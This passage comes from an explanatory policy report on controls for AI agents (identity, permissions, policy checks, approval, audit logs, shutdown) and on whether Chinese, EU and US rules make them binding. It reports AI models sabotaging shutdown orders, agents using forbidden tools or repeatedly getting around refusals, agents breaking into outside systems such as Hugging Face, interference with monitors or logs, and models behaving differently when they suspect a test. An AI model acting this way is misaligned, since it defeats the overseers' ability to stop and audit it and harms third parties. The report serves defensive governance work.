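- A colleague can carry out the shutdown when the person who set up the agent is away.

In this test, an agent's message that it has stopped does not count as evidence that it has. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that researchers have found some models occasionally sabotage a shutdown even when told to allow it, so the stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation. The firm should therefore repeat the drill, replacing the agent with a simple program that ignores the order and keeps trying to make payments.

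Matthew Rogers of CISA said of infrastructure operators' plans, "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work". He also warned that short, isolated tests can give false confidence. The firm should repeat the drill whenever it adds a tool or changes the harness, since either could give the agent a way to act that the old shutdown doesn't block.

### Should a firm correct the agent instead?

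The security company Check Point argues that every agent needs a kill switch but that firms should use it only as a last resort, according to the Finnish electronics magazine ETN. If an attacker has taken over an agent, the firm should stop it immediately and automatically. But Check Point considers it far more common for an agent to pursue its task too persistently, deleting files or using a forbidden tool when it meets an obstacle. Shutting down such an agent would also end its useful work and might leave a software migration half done. People may also look for ways around security software that interrupts them too often.

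Check Point prefers to compare each planned action with the original task, block the dangerous ones and suggest a safe alternative. In its own laboratory tests, this approach prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without any protection. Check Point has a product to promote, and its tests didn't measure how well a commercial product works.

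A hijacked agent and a confused one can look alike at first. Either might send a payment to a strange account, and the firm may not know for hours which kind it is dealing with. Agents that keep trying to get around refusals can also do serious harm without an attacker, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Correcting such an agent one action at a time gives it more chances to get around them.

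A firm can use both methods if it decides beforehand when to move from one to the other. The furniture maker could respond to a single refused call with a correction, such as suggesting that the agent ask the supplier for a missing invoice. If the agent tries a second time to get around the same refusal, the firm could pause it until someone has reviewed what happened. Any use of a credential outside the agent's task, or any sign that the agent has interfered with its monitor or log, should trigger the full shutdown, because the firm can no longer rely on its record of what the agent is doing.

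## Which of these requirements are binding, and where?

The furniture maker can largely decide for itself when to pause its agent or shut it down. A firm that uses an agent only to pay invoices probably has no legal duty to install a shutdown switch, or most of the other controls. Most of what governments have written specifically about agents is advice. The binding rules cover particular uses or devices, and several don't apply yet.

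### What happens to a firm that breaks a rule

The consequences depend on the kind of rule:

- A law binds everyone it covers, and a regulator or court can penalise those who break it. China Briefing (2026) gives the example of China's Personal Information Protection Law. Mishandling personal data can cost a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its turnover in the previous year.
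- A mandatory standard is a technical document that a law obliges firms to follow. China's Standardization Law forbids firms to make, sell, import or provide anything that falls short of one. A firm that does so may owe compensation and face penalties under other laws, such as the one on product quality.
- A recommended standard is voluntary. However, Chinese regulators often use such standards to judge whether a firm has obeyed a binding law, and state-owned companies may require them in tenders.
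- Guidance carries no penalty of its own, though a court might consider it when deciding whether a firm took reasonable care.
- A company promise binds only the companies that make it, and often nobody can enforce it. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may still break consumer law.

A firm can be liable for its agent's actions even when no rule mentions agents. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a Chinese legal commentary, describes a customer service agent that should only look up orders but issues refunds because its permissions are too broad. The authorities may find that the firm failed to set reasonable limits. The firm may also lose a dispute if it can't prove who authorized an action. Narrow permissions and good logs are therefore useful even where they are voluntary.

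### Advice from Chinese regulators

The opinions of 8 May 2026, which set out the three classes of decision, mainly direct the work of officials, and no regulator can fine a private firm simply for ignoring the opinions. According to Wang Xinrui, a lawyer cited in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, they give governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platforms rules for testing and introducing agents.

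Binding rules may come next in health care, transport, media and public security, where the opinions support mandatory standards. Officials are also exploring a registration platform for agents. The opinions encourage credit ratings for the industry and disciplinary action against companies that hide defects. But they also support a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027, so the same officials have to both promote and restrain agents.

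China's National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee (TC260) has drafted a guide to security when AI agents interact. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) says the draft covers how agents interact with one another and with external tools. The committee took comments from 29 July to 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The draft belongs to a series of practice guides, which are advisory even in their final form.

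On 14 September the Chinese government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, its third in three years. It pays closer attention to agents than earlier versions did. Zerkalo.az's *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ* lists excessive permissions, malicious instructions and leaked credentials among the risks it covers. The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products, the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

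A further TC260 draft, released on 15 July, would sort AI applications into five risk levels. The level would depend on where and for what task a firm uses the system, how capable and autonomous the system is, and how likely and how serious harm would be. An agent that acts alone would presumably get a higher level than a chatbot doing the same job. The draft is a recommended standard, but China Briefing expects that regulators could later attach filing, assessment or licensing duties to the higher levels.

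Industry bodies and ministries write narrower standards too. In October 2025 the software industry association published *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), which firms may adopt voluntarily or write into contracts. 雷达财经's *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) reports that the industry ministry has consulted on plans for standards covering agent interfaces and the security of applications that use the Model Context Protocol.

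### China's planned mandatory standard

The most important Chinese project for the six controls is a mandatory standard called "Basic security requirements for agent applications". China's national standards authority ordered work on it, along with 28 other mandatory standards, in a notice signed on 27 June 2026 (国家标准委, 2026).

The Q in the plan's number, 20263116-Q-252, means the standard is mandatory. The Cyberspace Administration of China is responsible for the standard and has assigned the technical work to TC260. The notice names three drafters: China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company; the China Electronics Standardization Institute; and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. The notice also requires an English edition.

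Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), which republishes an article from a telecommunications newspaper, describes the standard's intended scope as agent products and services offered to the public. The standard would therefore probably cover a commercial assistant that any small firm could sign up for, but not an agent that the furniture maker built only for its own staff. The boundary will depend on how the drafters define "the public".

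The standard should turn broad policy limits into requirements that a laboratory can test. It would then give regulators a legal basis for supervising and testing products and deciding which may enter the market. Xinhua's article mentions the risks of information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intention. These risks suggest what the standard will cover, but not what a developer would have to do.

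No draft appears to be public, so the clauses are unknown. The standard might require a person to approve every payment, or only payments above some limit. It might set a maximum time for an emergency shutdown, or not require one at all. Firms will normally have at least 60 days to comment on the draft before the authorities adopt it.

The notice gives the project 18 months, which would end in late December 2027. The authorities would then have to approve and publish the standard and set a date for it to take effect. If the drafters use all their time, the standard is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

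Xinhua calls this the world's first mandatory national standard for agent security. The claim is plausible, although Xinhua's article also praises China Mobile, one of the drafters, at length. Other countries have binding AI laws that aren't specific to agents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, has required human supervision of AI in high-impact areas such as health care and energy since January 2026.

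*Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent* may give an earlier indication of the drafters' thinking. It describes a planned recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, with a target date of March 2027. China Mobile, China's industry ministry and the phone makers vivo and ZTE support the recommendation. It would identify threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, and propose security measures for each. ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law.

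### Identity codes and agents on phones

China's identity-code standards are still guidance, with no date set for making them mandatory. ET Net's *智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026) reports only that the market regulator intends to do so "in due course". The article also reports that organisers issued the first codes, more than 2,000 of them, to agents in key industries at a meeting in Beijing on 21 July. That is enough for a trial, but a compulsory scheme would have to cover far more agents.

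Phones may get binding rules sooner. On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry published a notice on devices that come with an agent already installed, including phones, tablets and wearables. Such devices need a network access licence, for which a laboratory tests them. IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配* (2026) lists the main requirements:

- The laboratory must check, as part of the licence test, that the agent works properly with the device. Developers have to manage matters such as the agent's use of permissions, its network and data security, and how it carries out tasks.
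- A manufacturer that wants to upgrade the agent on devices already in use must send the ministry a plan, then a report after the upgrade. The new service can't formally open to users until the ministry has had experts assess it.
- App stores must get app developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may call their apps. An agent must not force its way into an app whose developer hasn't agreed.
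- App stores must check the agents they offer and require corrections or remove those that haven't passed the compatibility check.

The consent rule bears directly on the dispute over ByteDance's Doubao assistant. If the rule covers screen control, as its wording suggests, both the user and the app's developer must agree.

The notice uses "must" for the compatibility check, but says only that agents on these devices should carry a unique identity code "with reference to" the guidance standards. The codes could still become common before any mandatory standard exists, because manufacturers won't want to risk their licences by leaving them out. 天极网 (2026), a technology site, adds that a government research institute and testing bodies will build a database of compatible agent versions and device models.

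A manufacturer that fails the tests can't get a licence, and an agent that fails the compatibility check can lose its place in app stores. But the notice covers devices with preinstalled agents and the app stores that distribute agents for those devices. In China it would probably cover the agent on the delivery driver's tablet if that agent was preinstalled, but not the invoice agent on the firm's server. IT之家 lists four tasks and doesn't mention an audit log or an emergency shutdown in any of them.

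### Promises from Chinese companies, and laws to come

On 4 November twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Ant, issued a self-discipline convention on agents. 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that they promised risk assessments, monitoring while agents run, controls on behaviour, a "circuit breaker" for abnormal activity, and final user control over important matters.

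The circuit breaker is close to an emergency shutdown, but the commitment is general. According to IT之家's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》，抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为*, the convention carries out the self-regulation task in the May opinions, and the founding members will accept supervision by industry organisations and the public. Critics can therefore cite the convention if a member breaks its word, but that isn't a fine or a ban.

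Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* reports that China expects to introduce general AI legislation and specific rules for agents under its plan for digital development to 2030. The plan calls for identity standards but doesn't yet explain how an agent would prove that it has authority to act for a user. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that Wang Ruomeng, a senior planning official, said on 3 November that his agency was speeding up work on AI legislation. He also promised companies transition periods and regular reviews of rules that no longer fit.

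### When the EU's AI Act applies to an agent

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its strictest technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether an agent counts as one depends mainly on its use. The high-risk uses listed in the Act include screening job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness and acting as a safety component in critical infrastructure. An agent can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. A system with a listed use may be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

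Suppose the furniture maker opens a workshop in Ireland. The agent that pays its suppliers would not be high-risk. If the office manager asked the same agent to rank job applicants, it probably would be, even though the model, harness and tools were the same. A firm with a general-purpose agent may therefore want to block some tasks altogether, because one request from an employee could bring the agent under much stricter rules.

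Three articles bear on the six controls.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Other articles require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't prescribe chained hashes or any other protection against tampering.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. An agent controlling the timber kiln would need a safe temperature to fall back on. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a firm could comply with good monitoring and a reliable stop function.

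Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must resist outsiders who try to change its use or its output by exploiting weaknesses. Prompt injection fits this description well, although the article doesn't name it. An "appropriate" level is harder to define when nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely. A provider might argue that narrow permissions and policy checks are enough because they limit what a successful attack can do.

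None of these duties applies yet. EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once they apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will cover more agents because it applies to most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whatever customers use them for. Products must have secure default settings, protection against unauthorized access, and security updates. They must also be able to record relevant activity and let users turn that recording off. These duties start on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting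 it.

An agent installed on a laptop would normally count as a product under this law. An agent offered only as an online service generally would not, unless another product needs it to work. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is subject to lighter duties or none, so a free project such as OpenClaw may be exempt from most of the law, but a company that sells a product based on OpenClaw is not. The maximum fine for breaking the main security requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

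The act would help with harness flaws like those found in OpenClaw. It is less suited to cases where an agent works as designed but pays a forged invoice. It does not require an approval gate or an emergency shutdown.

### American standards and state laws

No federal law in the United States requires the six controls for agents in general. NIST writes voluntary standards and guidance. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards and research on agent security and identity. Its identity project is still at an early stage, and the incident guide it published with two other agencies in October is also voluntary. A government agency can make such documents binding on a particular company by writing them into a contract.

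California's 2026 executive order on emergency shutoffs also has limited reach. A governor's order directs state agencies and can influence companies through what the state buys, but it can't by itself require every private firm to build a shutdown switch. The state would need a statute, or a regulation based on one, to do that.

Several state laws do affect agents, mostly without prescribing technical controls:

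- Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and report certain serious incidents. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. These laws reach companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not a small firm that uses their models.
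- Another California law prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A firm sued over its agent's actions there would need another defence.
- Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which dates from 1999. Under it, computer programs can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A firm whose agent renewed a subscription without asking might therefore have to pay for it.

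The last two laws create a financial reason to have approval gates and logs, even though neither requires them. The office manager can't easily disown a contract that the agent agreed to while she was asleep.

### The six-agency guide

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries published in May 2026, is the most complete official guide to the six controls described here. ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. It has separate advice for developers, vendors and organisations that run agents. Its main recommendations on each control are:

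- Identity. Every agent should have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. A trusted registry should list all approved agents, and systems should refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it.
- Permissions. Agents should follow least privilege and must not be able to change their own privileges. Any delegation to another agent should have an expiry time and leave a record.
- Policy checks. Systems should check authority for each action. In one of the guide's examples, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool and exploits permissions that the system checked only at start-up. Agents should also be limited to approved tools and versions.
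- Approval. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Examples include resetting a system, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network.
- Logs. Records of tool use should be readable by people, and agents should have no write access to them. A request to delete a log should wait until a person has reviewed it.
- Shutdown. People should be able to interrupt an agent during a task. Systems should automatically restrict its permissions if it behaves unexpectedly, and operators should be able to return to an earlier version that worked.

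The agencies also recommend giving agents more access and independence in stages, and reducing both after failures. They want organisations to manage agents within their existing security programmes, because agents face many of the same threats as other software.

Some of the advice would be hard to follow literally. If every transfer of data out of the network needed approval, the office manager would have to approve each payment and each e-mail to a supplier, which would add to their approval fatigue. For moderately risky actions, the guide suggests having several agents approve them, but the agents may share the same weaknesses.

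The guide is voluntary, but a firm that ignored it and then lost its customers' data might struggle to explain to a court, an insurer or a regulator why it gave an agent broad access against its national agency's advice.

### The six controls by jurisdiction

The table covers the AI rules, product rules and official guides described above, but not general laws on contracts, liability and data protection. "Planned" means officials have announced work on a standard, and "absent" means none of these documents is known to cover the control. China's planned mandatory standard could eventually change all six entries in the first row, but the entries don't reflect it because its clauses are unknown.

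The EU requires human oversight in general, but not a person's approval of each action. The security duty in Article 15 may in practice require narrow permissions and policy checks, although the article mentions neither.

| Jurisdiction and scope | Identity | Permissions | Policy check | Approval | Audit log | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, agents in general | Advisory; mandatory standard planned | Advisory | Absent | Advisory | Planned | Absent, apart from company promises |
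| China, devices with preinstalled agents | Partly binding | Binding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| EU, high-risk AI systems | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, software and devices under the Cyber Resilience Act | Absent | Binding from December 2027 | Absent | Absent | Binding from December 2027 | Absent |
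| United States (federal), Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory |

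## Would binding technical rules for agents hold back innovation?

Few of the six controls are binding yet, and people who work on agents disagree about whether lawmakers should make more of them binding soon. Some want binding rules now, because an agent's mistakes often hurt people who never chose to use it. Others think it is too early to write technical rules for software that changes every few months. A middle group would let the law set the results an agent must achieve and leave the methods to its developer.

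Much of the American argument is on record because NIST (2026) asked for comments on the security of AI agents in January 2026. Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 930 submissions, though Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted just over 80 substantive ones. Most of the filings they list came from companies and trade associations, which would bear much of the cost of any rules. NIST wanted the comments for voluntary guidelines and hadn't proposed the mandates that some filers warned against.

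### The case for binding rules now

A firm decides how much to spend on its agent's safeguards, but other people bear part of the loss if the safeguards fail. Suppose a better policy check would cost the furniture maker £3,000 a year. It would save the firm an expected £2,000 in bad payments and its customers £4,000 in losses from leaked data. The total savings exceed the cost, but the firm itself would lose £1,000 a year, so it may well not buy the check. Outsiders were also affected in several of the 2026 laboratory cases, in which agents broke into systems whose owners had no part in the tests.

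Competition can discourage vendors from adding safeguards. Buyers can easily see that one agent finishes a job faster than another, but not whether an agent's log would reveal tampering. A vendor that adds approval gates, which slow its agent down, may therefore lose sales to one that doesn't. A binding minimum removes that disadvantage because every vendor has to meet it.

OpenAI came to support binding rules in September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wants Congress to require common tests, independent assessments and reports of serious incidents. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misbehaviour and promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems a model had broken into. The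 notification duty would probably have covered the Medicare breach.

But Lehane's proposed federal rules would apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models. They wouldn't cover the furniture maker, or a small company that sold it an invoice agent. Anthropic's draft federal bill is similar. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill covers only companies that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The government could block a model only if it foresaw a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Neither company is asking for a general rule on how narrow an agent's permissions should be.

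Xinhua argues that China's planned uniform mandatory standard is timely because the danger has spread from what a model writes to what an agent does. The standard is meant to set a minimum while leaving reasonable room for innovation. A May 2026 commentary from *People's Daily* compares rules to a seat belt and points out that an error by an agent with broad access to a computer does more harm than a wrong answer. In *China Daily*, Wen Yuheng says that "without ensuring safety, innovation could become a potentially destructive force".

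Supporters also expect rules to help the market grow. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST that security worries are holding back the use of agents. An office manager can't inspect an agent's code or test its shutdown, but if every agent on sale had passed the same tests, she could buy one without hiring a security expert. ET Net reports that Chinese officials also expect the new standards on how agents connect to let firms reuse common components and bring products to market sooner, though this forecast comes without figures.

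There is less evidence that voluntary controls lapse under competition. Replit announced better protections after its agent deleted a customer's database, and no law required it to. But it acted after the damage, and a customer choosing an agent today can't tell which vendors have added similar protections.

### The case for waiting

TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives, warned NIST that mandates imposed too early "could freeze security approaches in place" before developers knew which work best. CTA (2026), which represents consumer technology companies, also asked for flexibility while agents are at a "nascent stage."

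This worry has some support, because rules about particular message formats can go out of date within months. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, for example, put the tool's name into each request's header. A rule written that spring might have required gateways to read the name from the body, and vendors would have had to keep doing so even after a simpler way became available.

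However, some who make this argument expect rules to age more slowly. ACT (2026), an association of small software developers, says an overwhelming framework based on today's knowledge would probably be out of date in five to ten years. A modest rule could still do some good for several years, and lawmakers could revise it in the meantime.

ACT's stronger argument is that certification costs weigh more heavily on small developers. A £20,000 certificate would take 10% of annual sales for a developer that sells £200,000 a year, but only 0.01% for one that sells £200 million. An open-source project may have no sales and nobody to fill in the forms. ACT cites a Reuters report that high costs and a shortage of auditors for the US Defense Department's cyber security certification led some small suppliers to consider leaving the industry.

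Identity rules could be especially expensive. TechNet fears "pay to play" schemes in which an agent needs a costly certificate or a place on a private register before other services will deal with it. Wallsten and Oh Lam also single out identity, because several companies are promoting their own systems as the basis for a standard, and if NIST chose one, every other firm would have to build for it. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think any one company could currently dictate the rules, since the filers work on many different parts of agent systems.

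NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House go further, arguing that the big laboratories want rules that would protect their dominance and raise smaller rivals' costs. It is fair to suspect this of any company that asks for regulation, but a rule that exempts small developers is unlikely to raise their costs. The criticism would apply better to a general technical standard.

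Companies can also comply with rules without making their agents secure. TechNet warns that static compliance quickly goes out of date because developers keep changing models, tools and instructions. An agent that passes a test in January may be running on a different model by March. If the law required a person to approve every payment, an office manager could comply by clicking "approve" forty times a day, but at that rate she would catch very few bad payments.

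The Trump administration also prefers light rules. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies.

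The best-known estimate comes from the trade body CCIA, whose chief economist calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers all state AI laws, so it doesn't measure what a security standard for agents would cost.

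### The case for binding results and open methods

A design rule specifies what a developer must build, while an outcome rule, also called a performance rule, specifies what the product must achieve. For an emergency shutdown, a design rule might require a check in every inference engine, as in OpenAI's Control Room. An outcome rule might require that no tool call succeed more than one minute after a stop order, regardless of which mechanism blocks it.

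CCIA (2026) told NIST that government should "define what safety outcomes are required" and let industry decide how to build agents. The outcomes TechNet lists include least privilege, auditable actions, no unauthorized use of tools, and effective rollback and incident response. CCIA also accepts that a person should confirm consequential actions such as money transfers. Both trade bodies therefore agree with much of the aims of the six controls. But TechNet wants guidelines, and CCIA wants lawmakers to check first whether existing laws are enough, so neither is asking for a new binding duty.

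Both cite aviation, where regulators moved from uniform restrictions towards rules based on performance and risk. Those rules are law, and regulators enforce them using decades of accident reports. The comparison therefore supports binding requirements for outcomes at least as well as it supports voluntary guidance, and it suggests that regulators would need much better data on agent failures.

An opinion article in Gulf News offers a short rule for shutdowns that specifies outcomes. A firm should "prove what can be stopped, identify what may continue" and show how it will correct mistakes. This rule would suit both the furniture maker's payments and its timber kiln, even though the safest ways to shut them down are quite different.

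CEI (2026), a free-market research group, recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms try a new product under supervision and with limited exposure. These are different from the software sandboxes that contain an agent. For example, a financial regulator could let twenty small firms use payment agents with a £500 limit for six months, and could publish every error. This would produce some of the missing data before anyone wrote a permanent rule. The results would probably look better than those from ordinary use, because the firms would have volunteered and would know that the regulator was watching.

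**Rules by authority or sector.** ACT would base duties on what an agent can do and the data it can reach, because the same model is far more dangerous with a payment tool than without one. TechNet contrasts an agent that drafts marketing copy with one that can change a live database. Regulators who already understand banking or health care could set the details for their own sectors. The disadvantage is that the furniture maker's agent might come under several sets of rules, because it reads mail, keeps accounts and makes payments.

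**Liability.** A government could also leave both methods and targets to firms and make them pay for the harm they cause. CCIA regards existing consumer protection law as a baseline for this. Liability works best if the victim knows who caused the harm and the firm can afford to pay. Neither is certain with agents. Two organisations hadn't noticed that Anthropic's models had got into their systems, and a small firm might go bankrupt before compensating everyone on a leaked customer list. A duty to keep logs would make liability work better, since victims need evidence.

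Liability can also make voluntary standards hard to avoid. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers to write it into their terms. If they are right, small firms would still face compliance costs without a mandatory standard, and judges and insurers would decide the details, probably with less public consultation.

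### Which requirements would last

Riggs and colleagues report broad agreement that the basic principles of computer security still apply to agents but need adapting. For each control, the table lists the principle behind it separately from one possible design. The last column shows whether a laboratory could test the result with current methods.

| Control | A rule tied to one design | A rule about the result | Testable now? |
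|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every agent carries a code in one national format | The firm can show which agent took any action and for whom | Yes |
| Permissions | Firms grant access by role | The agent can't use tools or data outside a written scope | Yes, once someone has set the scope |
| Policy check | A second model judges each tool call | Planted instructions rarely cause harm, and ordinary tasks still finish | Only roughly |
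| Approval | A person approves every payment | Reviewers refuse most planted bad requests | Yes, but results vary between reviewers |
| Audit log | The log uses a named hash function and file format | An outsider can detect changes and reconstruct an action | Yes |
| Shutdown | Every inference engine checks a central list | Within a set time, no tool call succeeds and no credential works | Yes, in a drill |

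Saltzer and Schroeder already knew about least privilege, protected logs and the ability to revoke access in 1975. These principles still applied after the move from shared mainframes to cloud services, and there is little reason to think that the next kind of agent will make them obsolete. A tester can also check them without knowing how the model works, for example by trying a revoked key or by altering a log entry and seeing whether the change can be detected.

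The details are less stable. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, several filers say standards for logging and monitoring agents are underdeveloped, and many consider NIST's existing identity guidelines a good but incomplete basis. A rule could still require a firm to be able to trace every payment, without specifying which fields the firm's tokens must contain.

Defences against prompt injection are the hardest to write into law because developers haven't settled on a design and the tests keep going out of date. Leading models now resist AgentDojo's standard attacks, but attacks written for a particular defence can still get past it. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that two research organisations told NIST of attacks that adapt to a defence and succeed more than 90% of the time. A legal limit on the attack success rate would mean little unless the law also specified who writes the attacks and how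 often they change them.

Lawmakers could still require at least one fixed check outside the model. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies support, were among those who told NIST that agents need one. The requirement is partly a design rule, but it would probably last because it addresses models' inability to reliably separate instructions from data. It would also leave developers free to use permission lists, origin tracking or methods not yet invented.

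Outcome rules also have a weakness, because developers can prepare for the test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory because their software recognized the test. Agents might also behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, since some models already produce reasoning about whether they are in a simulation. Tests of permissions and revocation are less vulnerable to this problem, because a revoked key should fail whether or not the model detects the test.

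### What happened with rules for payments and devices

The closest comparison is probably strong customer authentication, which EU law has required for most electronic payments since 2019. The customer must give two of three kinds of proof: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; or something she is, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the resulting code must also work only for that amount and payee. The furniture maker's approval record uses much the same idea.

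The 2024 *Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without, especially among card payments. Card fraud was about ten times more common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the authentication requirement may not apply. Payments abroad also differ in other ways, so the requirement may not explain the whole gap. Authentication also offers little protection when a fraudster persuades the customer to approve the payment, which is the aim of the forged e-mail from Harlow Timber.

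The costs are harder to measure. Before the rule took effect, 451 Research forecast in a study for the payments company Stripe, which commissioned it, that the rule would cost Europe's online economy €57 billion in the first year. Regulators then gave online shops and banks until the end of 2020 to prepare to apply the rule to card purchases. Many later figures on abandoned purchases come from payment companies, some of which sell tools to reduce the problem. It is also difficult to tell an annoyed customer who gave up from a thief stopped by the check.

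The payment rule regulates both design and outcomes. A payment provider can skip the extra identity check for card purchases of up to €100 if its fraud rate stays at or below 0.13%, up to €250 at 0.06%, and up to €500 at 0.01%. Regulators could do the same for agents, so that vendors with few bad payments would have to ask for approval less often. They would first need reliable reports of losses, which banks already had to collect but most agent vendors don't. The rule also supports one concern of those who want to wait before regulating, because it was written on the assumption that customers would be there to prove who they were, which fits badly with an agent that pays bills at two in the morning.

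Britain's rules for connected devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, are much simpler. Since April 2024, manufacturers may not ship products with a shared default password. They must also publish a contact for reporting vulnerabilities and say how long they will provide security updates. The government first tried a voluntary code of 13 guidelines in 2018, then made only these three law.

The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, has surveyed whether device makers worldwide give researchers a way to report vulnerabilities. Slightly under 10% did in 2018, and only about 27% did after four years of the voluntary code, even though publishing a contact costs almost nothing. This supports the claim that firms can neglect even cheap controls when nobody requires them. However, the survey covered only published policies, so it can't show whether fewer devices were hacked or fewer new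 ones reached the shops.

A similar minimum for agents might ban shared keys, require a way to revoke access, and make vendors state how long they will keep fixing security flaws. It wouldn't stop prompt injection, and an attacker could still do a lot of damage within the agent's permissions. But these duties don't depend on how the model works, and a small developer could probably meet them cheaply.

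### What privacy and labour rules did to innovation

The most discouraging figures for supporters of early rules concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using an economic model of the market, they estimated that the law reduced app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

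Many of the apps that left had few users, so their exit may not have harmed the public much. Janssen and colleagues worry more about the new apps that were never launched. Developers can't tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so if half as many people try, fewer apps will succeed. The same could apply to agents, since OpenClaw was a free project that spread much further than most such projects.

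Their estimate is uncertain because the law affected most of the store at once, which makes it hard to know what would have happened without it. Their model also leaves out the value of the privacy that people gained. GDPR covers nearly everything a company does with personal data, often in general terms that a small developer might need a lawyer to interpret. A short, testable list of rules for agents should cost less to comply with. Some exits would be desirable, since a security rule is partly meant to remove agents whose access nobody can revoke.

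*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied French labour rules, many of which apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. It found that the share of firms with patents dropped sharply just below that threshold. When demand for their products rose, firms just below it increased their innovation less than others, presumably because growth would bring them under the rules. The paper estimated that the regulations acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%.

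That total depends on their economic model, and patents miss many software improvements. The rules in question concerned matters such as works councils, so the 5.4% can't be applied to a standard for agents. The warning about thresholds does carry over, because exempting small firms protects them from fixed costs but gives them a reason to stay small.

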